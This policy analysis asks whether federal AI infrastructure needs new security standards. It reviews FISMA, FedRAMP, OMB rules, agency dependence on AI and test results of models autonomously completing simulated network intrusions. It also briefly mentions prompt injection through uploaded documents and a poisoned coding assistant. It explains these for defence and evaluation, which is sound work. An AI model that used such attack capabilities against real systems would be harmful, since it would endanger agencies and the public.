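# Securing the infrastructure behind US federal AI systems against AI-enabled cyberattack

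## Federal AI systems, the computers that run them and the rules they fall under

US federal agencies use AI systems for everyday work such as writing software, spotting fraud and searching their own records. The machines that run these systems may be in an agency's own server room, a commercial cloud or the data center of the company that made the model. AI infrastructure is the hardware, networks, storage, management systems and facilities used to train and run AI models. Attackers who break into it can read, change or stop what runs there, and they now have AI tools of their own. Are the security rules that already bind federal agencies enough to protect this infrastructure, or should the government write new minimum standards for it?

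The case for new standards has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Critical federal workflows depend on AI. (A critical workflow is a federal process whose failure or corruption would seriously harm people, public money, safety or security.)
2. AI has made attackers more capable.
3. The infrastructure that hosts AI has weaknesses that ordinary security controls miss. (A control is a single safeguard, such as multi-factor login or logging.)
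4. Current federal rules do not close those weaknesses.
5. Therefore the government needs minimum security standards graded by workload sensitivity. (A workload is one use of a model together with its data, its permissions and the systems it can reach. Its sensitivity is the harm that would follow if its data leaked, if its outputs or actions became corrupt, or if it stopped.)

The argument depends most on its premise about current rules. If those rules already cover the weak points and agencies simply fail to follow them, the remedy is staff, money and enforcement, and a new standard would only add to the requirements those agencies are not meeting. The premise that agencies depend on AI determines how much harm a break-in could do. If they used models only to edit memos, most break-ins would do little harm. More capable attackers add urgency, but the argument holds without them, since a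 weak host is also vulnerable to attackers using older methods. Even if all four premises are true, the argument still assumes that a written minimum standard would change what the operators of these machines do.

The fourth premise has some official support. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, finds a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data center security. But general federal security rules also cover federal computers that host AI, so the lack of an AI standard proves a gap only if those rules fail to cover the particular weak spots.

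### Attacker's tool, defender's tool, target

Policy documents often conflate three roles of AI that the argument needs to distinguish. An attacker can use AI as a tool to find flaws or carry out an intrusion, even against a victim that owns no AI. A defender can also use it as a tool. Guo and Tomlinson, for example, suggest having a model examine prompts before they reach the main one. AI can also be the target, when someone attacks the model or the machines it runs on, perhaps with methods that are decades old. The second premise is about tools and the third is about targets, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, evidence that a model has become better at hacking doesn't show whether a rack of AI chips is easy to hack.

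Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new avenue of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order sets up classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyber operations and directs agencies to expand their AI-enabled defenses. A presidential memorandum three days later directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing the data centers.

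The same company can produce both an attacking tool and a service that federal customers need someone to protect. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI had opened its GPT-5.6 models to government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of its advanced models took part in an autonomous attack.

### The stack, from the building to the agent

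Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office ask an AI assistant to summarize claimants' files. The bottom layer of the system behind that assistant is the facility, which consists of the site, the building and the industrial control equipment that manages power and cooling. The facility houses servers packed with accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known type. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, and high-speed links within and between racks let thousands of them work as one machine. Storage systems hold the files and the models.

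Administrators configure, update and restart the servers through a set of systems called the management plane. Much of it works through the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each server's motherboard that operates independently of the server's operating system. The software layers above the hardware include drivers, libraries and schedulers that determine where each job runs.

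The next layer is the model itself, which for practical purposes is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The application runs on top of the model. In the benefits office, it takes the caseworker's question through a gateway, fetches the claimant's records from an agency database, sends both to the model and returns the answer. If the office also lets the assistant correct a record or release a payment, the assistant is an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to take actions beyond producing text for a person to read. Guo and Tomlinson count such agents among a data center's possible "insiders", along with employees and contractors, because they act autonomously.

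An attack can start in the hardware beneath an AI system or in the input to its model. Someone who controls a server's baseboard management controller can change how the server starts up, and so tamper with everything that runs on it, without the operating system's own defenses detecting the change. A claimant could also make the agent misbehave without touching the hardware, by uploading a document that contains hidden instructions (prompt injection). An infrastructure standard deals mainly with the layers below the model, and NIST's draft covers only part of those. It divides the computing environment into four zones and leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to separate work.

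### Who runs the machines

An agency can get its AI in three ways. One is to run a model on its own machines. The simplest option is an open model, whose developer has published the weights. The data can then stay within the agency, but the agency is responsible for every layer of the stack.

It can build on a government cloud instead. A commercial provider sets up a version of its service for public-sector customers, and the agency puts its applications there. One recent offering is the Intelligent Computing Platform of a Maryland company called US AI, on which, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*, agencies can develop and run applications, agents and workflows with approved models of their choice. (The General Services Administration, or GSA, also runs a shared service for trying out models from several vendors. It is called USAi,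 and it is a different thing.)

The agency can also open accounts on a vendor's hosted model, as with ChatGPT Enterprise. Perplexity, an AI search company, has just joined this market. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3 that Perplexity was the first company to complete the government's new fast-track security certification for cloud services at the level closest to the old "moderate". FedRAMP, the program that grants these certificates, designed the fast track for services built on infrastructure it has already certified, so a second company normally owns the machines that the vendor's service runs on.

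The usual division of labor looks like this, though contracts differ:

| What needs securing | Agency-run machines | Government cloud | Vendor's hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, chips | Agency | Cloud provider | Vendor, or the cloud company it rents from |
| Management plane, system software | Agency | Cloud provider | Vendor and its cloud company |
| Model weights | Agency | Cloud provider or model owner; the agency, if it brings its own model | Vendor |
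| Application and agents | Agency | Agency | Vendor, within settings the agency chooses |
| User accounts, permissions, data put in | Agency | Agency | Agency |

An agency remains responsible for controlling access to its data whichever cloud service it uses. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* tells agencies to check, before choosing any cloud service, that they can connect their own login system to it, receive its logs, protect the administrator accounts and set the rules for sharing, retention and encryption. An agency that skips these checks can leak data even if the host is secure.

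Shared machines also create what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". The customer wants its data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights and algorithms, and the data center's operator worries about malicious code from either of them. Each depends on precautions by the others that it cannot easily inspect. When an agency runs an open model on its own hardware, it is the only party involved, which makes that arrangement attractive if the agency has people who can run it.

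### What there is to protect

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) sets agencies' security duties. Its *Definitions* section in the U.S. Code defines information security as protecting integrity, confidentiality and availability, each of which can fail in a different way on an AI host.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not authorized to see it. If the system does not properly clear a shared GPU's memory when a job ends, the next customer may be able to read the data left there. In the benefits office, that data could be part of a claimant's file.

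Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Researchers have shown that a "Rowhammer" attack, which repeatedly accesses some memory cells until neighboring ones change value, works on GPUs and can badly degrade a model's accuracy. The assistant would keep responding but give wrong answers, and if it is an agent that handles payments, it would make wrong payments.

Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can write inputs that require unusually heavy computation and send them in bulk until the service slows or stops. Caseworkers who have given up their old way of working then have no backup.

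### From the statute to a running system

FISMA's *Federal agency responsibilities* section in the U.S. Code requires the head of each agency to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" from a breach. This duty extends to systems that a contractor operates on the agency's behalf, so the agency remains responsible for AI it rents.

An agency follows five steps to decide whether an individual system can go into use. First, it describes the use and draws a boundary around the system, treating any cloud service inside the boundary as a component. Second, it uses the formula in a NIST standard, FIPS 199, to categorize the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. Third, it takes the baseline, the set of controls required for every system at that impact level, from NIST's catalog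 and tailors it to its case. Fourth, it puts the controls in place and tests them. Fifth, a senior official reviews the results and decides whether to issue an authorization to operate, which formally accepts the system's remaining risk. The authorization names the approved use, the information involved, the required settings and any restrictions.

The agency then monitors the system for as long as it runs. It must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year and keep plans for continuity of operations. An independent evaluator, normally the agency's inspector general, examines the whole security program annually. The agency must notify Congress of a major incident within seven days of having reasonable grounds to conclude that one occurred.

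Federal rules therefore already grade protection by potential harm. A new standard would have to add a way of grading that accounts for what an AI workload can reach and do, along with controls for things like accelerator memory and model weights. NIST can add such controls through overlays, which are sets of changes that adapt a baseline to one kind of system. It is preparing overlays for AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September 29 executive order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the old term, so both terms now appear in federal texts with the same meaning.

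The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services that process unclassified information, so that each agency need not repeat the full assessment. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires agencies to presume that this assessment is adequate for their own authorizations, but lets them demand more if they can demonstrate a need. FedRAMP does not accept risk on anyone's behalf. It replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" in 2026 because far too many people had mistaken its approval for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

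It also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes A to D. A class measures how much information a provider commits to supplying about its security, and how often. FedRAMP warns that it does not indicate how secure the service is or how sensitive the agency's system may be. Class C is adequate for most low- and moderate-impact systems, and for some high-impact ones with extra safeguards. Class D is for services whose failure could cripple an agency or lead to deaths. Under the 2026 rules, a provider can reach Class D only through the older route, Rev5, with an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), new applications through Rev5 end on June 11, 2027, and as of June 2026 a Class D pilot on the fast track had not yet begun. Unless that pilot succeeds or the deadline is extended, new services for the most critical workloads will have no route to authorization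 after that date.

A certificate's reliability depends on the evidence behind it, and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, has found reasons for doubt. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, reported that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product even though the company could not fully explain how it protects sensitive data moving between servers and government reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, added that the "independent" assessors are paid by the companies they assess. These findings are reasons not to treat a certificate as proof that the layers an agency cannot see are secure, though neither shows that a break-in occurred, and both reports predate the 2026 rules.

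### Who may do what

Authority in this area is split among five bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets security policy for agencies, oversees their compliance and decides which cloud services fall within FedRAMP's scope. NIST writes the standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, but cannot enforce them. The power to make a standard mandatory belongs to the Secretary of Commerce.

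The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles operations. The statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow, and hunt for threats inside the agencies' systems with or without advance notice. A directive has to fit OMB's policies, and OMB can have it revised or repealed if it does not.

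GSA runs FedRAMP and grants its certifications. FedRAMP says it can do little beyond requesting corrective action when a provider or agency ignores the process, though a provider that stops meeting the ongoing requirements loses its certification. Congress set the legal provisions on agencies' duties and OMB's role in FedRAMP to expire on December 23, 2027.

National security systems, the federal systems for intelligence, military command and similar functions, follow separate rules. President Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems on June 12, 2026, in the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). Its members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the National Security Agency (NSA). Agencies that own or operate these systems must comply with the committee's directives. NIST's standards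 are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, and the director of the NSA can issue emergency directives.

Which of the two sets of rules applies to a system depends on its purpose or on whether it holds classified information, not on its hardware. The same model on the same type of server falls under CISA's directives when it drafts letters for a civilian benefits office, and under the committee's when it supports an intelligence operation.

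## When a federal workflow depends critically on AI

The first premise in the case for new standards is that critical federal workflows depend on AI. Agencies use a great deal of AI, but they don't necessarily depend on it. If an office uses a chatbot only to polish its letters, losing the chatbot for a month would make the letters clumsier but wouldn't stop the office's work.

### Four questions

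A critical workflow depends critically on AI if a fault in the AI could make the workflow fail or go badly wrong before staff could catch the fault or work around it. Four questions help determine whether a workflow meets this definition.

A person can catch a mistake in an AI's advice before it does harm, but there is no such check when the AI makes the decision itself or carries it out through other software. People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, however, and an official who approves every recommendation without opening the file has in effect let the AI decide. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites a review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight got worse once an automated system offered an answer.

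If an attacker alters a model to give slightly wrong answers, people may not notice for months, whereas they would notice an outage within minutes.

The agency can undo some errors, such as a wrong figure in a draft or, sometimes, a wrong payment, but it cannot undo an injury or the leak of a secret.

To do the work without the AI system, staff need the skills, the records and enough people, and an agency can lose any of these while the software stays the same. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at an event that he no longer thinks the government has the resources to keep a person in the loop. He would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection who spoke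 at the same event wanted to keep people involved.

Two combinations of answers make a workflow critically dependent on AI. In the first, harmful errors would take effect and become hard to reverse before anyone caught them. In the second, nobody else could do the work during an outage, so it would stop for longer than the public could tolerate.

### Three hypothetical workloads

Workload A is an assistant that summarizes public comments on proposed rules. Staff read the summaries and then write the final rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, already uses a similar tool that groups comments from Regulations.gov by theme, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026).

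Workload B is an agent that reads disability claims, approves those that meet the criteria and issues the payments. It passes the rest to human examiners.

Workload C is a model that a federal security team has fine-tuned on reports of unpatched vulnerabilities in federal systems. Analysts ask it which flaws to fix first.

| | A: comment assistant | B: claims agent | C: vulnerability model |
|---|---|---|---|
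| Does it advise, decide or act? | Advises | Decides and acts | Advises |
| How soon would someone notice an error? | Perhaps only when a commenter complains that the agency ignored an argument | Weeks for a missing payment; possibly years for a payment to a fraudster | When an attacker uses a flaw that the model ranked low |
| Can the agency undo it? | Usually, since it still has the original comments | Partly; it can send back pay but may never recover stolen money | It can correct a bad ranking but cannot take back a leak |
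| Can staff do without it? | Yes, more slowly | Only if the agency has kept enough trained examiners | Yes, from the original reports |

B depends critically on AI under nearly any definition. Its most dangerous errors are payments to fraudsters, which are also the hardest to notice because fraudsters won't complain the way genuine claimants do when they receive nothing. A doesn't depend critically on AI as long as someone still reads a fair sample of the original comments.

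The analysts could do their jobs without C, so it scores low on a test of dependence. Yet someone who copied the model, or found a way to query it, might obtain a list of ways into federal networks. The four questions are about corruption and outage, but C's main danger is disclosure. A standard that protected only the systems agencies cannot do without would therefore miss some of the systems most worth attacking. The premise about dependence needs to be paired with a second premise, that some AI systems hold information whose disclosure would do serious harm, whether or not anyone relies on them.

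No federal system with B's full powers is publicly known. The closest known examples do not pay anyone. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) describes agents that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to process requests in three of its offices, including Appeals. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the agents, said they will not disburse funds or make final decisions. Salesforce also holds a contract worth up to $1.6 billion with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), under which agents will route triage cases and verify benefits.

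### "High-impact AI" and "high-value assets"

Federal policy has a category called high-impact AI, which overlaps only partly with critical dependence. Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued on April 3, 2025, defines it as AI whose output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on such things as a person's rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or information that the government has marked as sensitive. Under the memo, agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including ruling on requests for federal benefits, so B would clearly qualify. A probably would not, since a summary is rarely the principal basis of a rule.

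Whether M-25-21 covers C is uncertain. The memo covers sensitive information only where the AI's output drives a decision about it, and its account of AI risk expressly excludes the confidentiality of training data, which is what makes C dangerous. OMB also keeps the memo's process separate from the authorization to operate, where agencies address system security, so an agency could comply fully with M-25-21 while running its AI on a badly protected server.

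The memo gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put minimum practices in place for every high-impact use. They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and give affected people a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency must safely stop any use that doesn't meet these requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt once the agency's chief AI officer has certified them.

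That officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Under the second ground, an agency that can no longer run a benefits program without its model has a better argument for a waiver than one that could switch the model off tomorrow, even though greater dependence ought to bring closer scrutiny.

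Compliance has been incomplete. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five deployed high-impact AI uses at the IRS and found no documented impact assessment for two of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on how agencies read the words "principal basis". FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that the memo presumes to be high-impact but that agencies had decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analyzed the data, called the definition "extremely narrow". The Office of Personnel Management also reads it narrowly. Hiring is on the memo's presumed list, but FedScoop's *OPM memo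 attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported the office's view that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact. Yet an AI that only ranks applicants can still determine which ones a busy manager reads about.

The high-impact label is also a poor guide to whether staff could manage without the system. A model that recommends treatment is high-impact even if doctors could decide without it. A tool that writes most of an agency's software may never count as high-impact, even if the agency would find it very hard to give up.

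In federal cybersecurity, a "high-value asset" is information or a system so important that its loss or corruption would seriously damage an agency's mission or the country. The designation applies to the system and its data and doesn't assess any use of AI, so a claims database can be a high-value asset with no AI connected to it. If an agency then connects an AI agent to that database, the agent gives attackers a new way in, even if the agent itself isn't designated a high-value asset.

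### What agencies report

The broadest count of federal AI use is the AI use-case inventory, which civilian agencies must compile every year. The 2025 edition, which OMB released in consolidated form in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports one-year growth of 105%, starting from a lower 2024 figure than Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which reports 69%.

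Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did. A listed use also isn't necessarily one that anyone relies on. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026), and the rest were still in preparation or already retired.

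Agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact, and the VA accounted for 215 of them. The VA's entries include a tool that summarizes clinical data and another that detects unusual behavior on its network and responds automatically. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, just over half, support service delivery and benefits processing. These entries are worth examining for critical dependence on AI, but the published descriptions lack the detail needed to confirm or rule it out in any single case.

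GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that the number of generative AI uses listed in 11 agencies' inventories rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

The Pentagon does not contribute to the civilian inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives the department's own total as 378 AI uses in February. That total looks almost meaningless beside the figures for GenAI.mil, an internal platform for commercial chatbots that the department opened in December 2025. The department's chief technology officer said in June that 1.5 million people were using the platform, compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).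 In April a senior official said that staff had used it to build 100,000 agents (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The department's counts of 378 uses and 100,000 agents evidently measure different things. One "use" may be a targeting system or a chatbot with a million users. A "user" may have logged in only once, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to, and an "agent" may be a saved set of instructions that its maker never reopened.

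### What the inventories leave out

The 2025 inventory cannot measure dependence on AI because its coverage is incomplete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence community, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may also withhold entries from the public version on legal grounds. According to Brookings, the data are self-reported and omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

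Twenty common kinds of use need no individual entry unless they are high-impact. An agency only certifies that it has them. Summarizing long reports is on this list, so A might never appear as a separate system. The list also includes generating code and managing security controls with AI, and those exemptions are harder to justify. An agency whose developers and network defenders both work through AI has a lot to lose, yet it may report that reliance only by ticking two boxes on a form.

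The form has fields for what problem the AI solves, who supplied it and whether it has an authorization to operate, but it also lacks fields for how long the work could continue during an outage and whether anyone could still do it by hand. The nearest field covers whether the use has an appropriate fail-safe, and it applies only to fully deployed high-impact uses. Brookings found that over 85% of such uses lacked at least some of the risk information that OMB requires. Those uses may still have safeguards, but nobody outside the agency can tell.

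The inventories are therefore good evidence that agencies have adopted AI but poor evidence of how much they depend on it. They also probably overstate dependence by listing research projects that no workflow relies on, and understate it by combining everyday tools that thousands of people rely on into a single entry.

### Many agencies, few suppliers

So far the test has covered one workflow at a time. Fifty agencies could each pass it and still be in trouble if they all relied on the same model or cloud and lost it at the same time. They would then be competing for the contractors and spare staff that each had planned to call on.

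ARI makes this argument about the whole economy to support its proposal that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure. A handful of companies make the foundation models on which other AI products run, and train them on much the same data. When many organizations use the same model, which NIST calls "algorithmic monoculture," they are liable to fail in the same way at the same time. A successful attack on the model could reach every system built on it.

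ARI's most telling example is a July 2025 attack on software distribution. An attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. Clouds also concentrate physical risk. ARI notes that Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

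None of this measures how concentrated *federal* use is. ARI's figures on federal adoption date from 2022 to 2024, and it does not report what share of agency work runs on each provider. In the inventory, GovExec counted 25 uses built on Anthropic's Claude and 102 on versions of Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot therefore accounts for less than 3% of all entries, but its share of actual use is surely higher, because agencies can report everyday chatbot use collectively. According to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

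Adding AI suppliers protects a workflow only partially. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini alone and now also offers ChatGPT and Grok, so a fault in one model need not stop the work. But a fault in the platform's own login system could still cut people off from all three. Concentrating workloads with a large cloud company also has a benefit, because it can afford a security team that a small agency cannot. Whether that makes sense for a given workload depends on whether the better defense makes up for the larger loss when it fails.

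Agencies have already had to plan for the loss of a major supplier, though for political reasons. In February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology by the end of September at the latest. In late August, a judge held that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The phase-out is a weak test of dependence because agencies had months to find a replacement, which they would not have in an attack or outage. But it shows that many agencies can lose the same model at once even without a cyberattack.

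### How much of this is still peripheral?

Plenty of people who work with agencies think that AI has not yet got very far into the government's business. Two partners at the consulting firm McKinsey, writing in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, see many leaders using it for personal productivity or for isolated pilots that leave the surrounding process as it was. In most cases, they write, the experiments have not yet had a significant effect on agencies' missions. (They also recommend redesigning whole workflows around AI, which is the kind of project consultants sell.)

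Most of the details suggest that federal agencies do not depend critically on AI. Brookings found that, where agencies gave a project's stage, nearly 60% of projects were pilots or not yet deployed. A State Department official told Will that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average, which is helpful but does not make it essential. Many agencies got their models for $1 or less for a year, and GAO's chief scientist expects federal use to slow over the next eight to ten months as those deals expire, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If an agency can limit its use of a tool because the price rose, it does not depend critically on that tool.

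This is persuasive about the typical use, but the argument for minimum standards only requires that some critical workflows depend on AI. The best evidence that some do is military. GAO describes Maven, a Pentagon system that finds and identifies objects in imagery and video in near real time. ARI reports that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent program in 2026, intending to build it into command and control across the armed forces, and that US forces have used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building, and there may be no time to notice the error first. But military command systems fall under the separate rules for national security systems, so a civilian standard would not cover the systems that provide the strongest evidence for the premise.

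It is plausible but unproven that some civilian federal workflows depend critically on AI. Agencies use AI in health care, law enforcement and benefits, where errors can seriously harm people, but published evidence does not show that any of those workflows would stop without it. This is a reason to apply strict requirements to the few workloads that resemble B or C, and ordinary security rules to the thousands that resemble A.

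An agency can drift into depending on AI without buying anything new, so it should not wait until the dependence is obvious. Suppose an AI handles most routine claims well for two years, and the agency does not replace examiners who retire. The model, server and paperwork are unchanged, and the inventory has no field to show the agency's growing dependence, so the agency would discover it during the first long outage.

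## What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

The second premise in the case for new standards is that AI has made attackers more capable. AI could do this in four ways: finding unknown flaws faster, turning published flaws into working attacks faster, running many intrusions at once, and reducing the skill an attacker needs. Each calls for a different defense. Quick patching, for example, stops attacks on published flaws but not on flaws that only the attacker knows.

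By December 2026, real attacks had shown that AI lets one group target many victims at once, and the FBI had warned that it lets people with little skill take part in attacks. The evidence that AI finds new flaws faster still comes mostly from tests.

### Finding unknown flaws

A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, usually because the maker doesn't know about it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a set of challenges in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite". (Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a rough guide to what a model finds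 difficult.)

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and in September 2026 named Astra its first Critical model.

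A model's ability to find zero-days in tests helps attackers only if they use that ability in attacks. In July 2026, an FBI official said that attackers had not exploited AI-discovered flaws at scale. The attacks that autumn don't contradict his statement. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on November 30, covers software that uses AI agents to automate the stages of an intrusion. According to the alert, these tools don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

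The official's remark is good evidence against a flood of attacks using AI-discovered flaws by July, but it doesn't rule out a few careful ones. A victim can rarely tell whether a person or a model found the flaw that let the attacker in, and a spy agency with a new zero-day has every reason to use it sparingly.

### From published flaw to working attack

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they try to exploit it before customers install the fix. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, examined flaws that attackers first exploited after a fix came out. The average time between fix and exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023.

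The models of 2023 were nowhere near able to run an attack by themselves, so AI agents can't have caused that fall, and attackers had already become very fast without them.

Defenders have become slower to patch software flaws. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which the median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws. GitLab sells tools for this problem, but the figures are Verizon's.

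If AI makes attackers faster still, the organizations that lose most will probably be those that already patch quickly by older standards. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a published flaw. An organization that patches in 43 days is exposed for 38 of them, and one that patches in three days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five hours, the first organization's exposure grows to almost 43 days, while the second goes from safe to exposed for most of its three days. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different years and different sets of flaws. A CISA directive sets the patching deadlines for federal agencies, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

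### How far a model gets on its own

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out on its own. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and involves a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

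In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which also finished "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems. In December, AISI published results from a much harder range, "Zero Energy".

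| Published | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
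| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six, but not the difference between none and all on Zero Energy.

The two older ranges were easy targets because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

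Zero Energy addresses part of that objection. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted no route to compromise, so the models had to find their own way to administrative control of the research network. They did so by forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

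Several things still made the job easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they therefore skipped much of the work of getting in. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organizations, including federal agencies, now rely heavily on cloud services.

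Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, because although the simulation's lack of defenders matters a great deal, many organizations also have no one monitoring their networks overnight.

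### How fast the ability is growing

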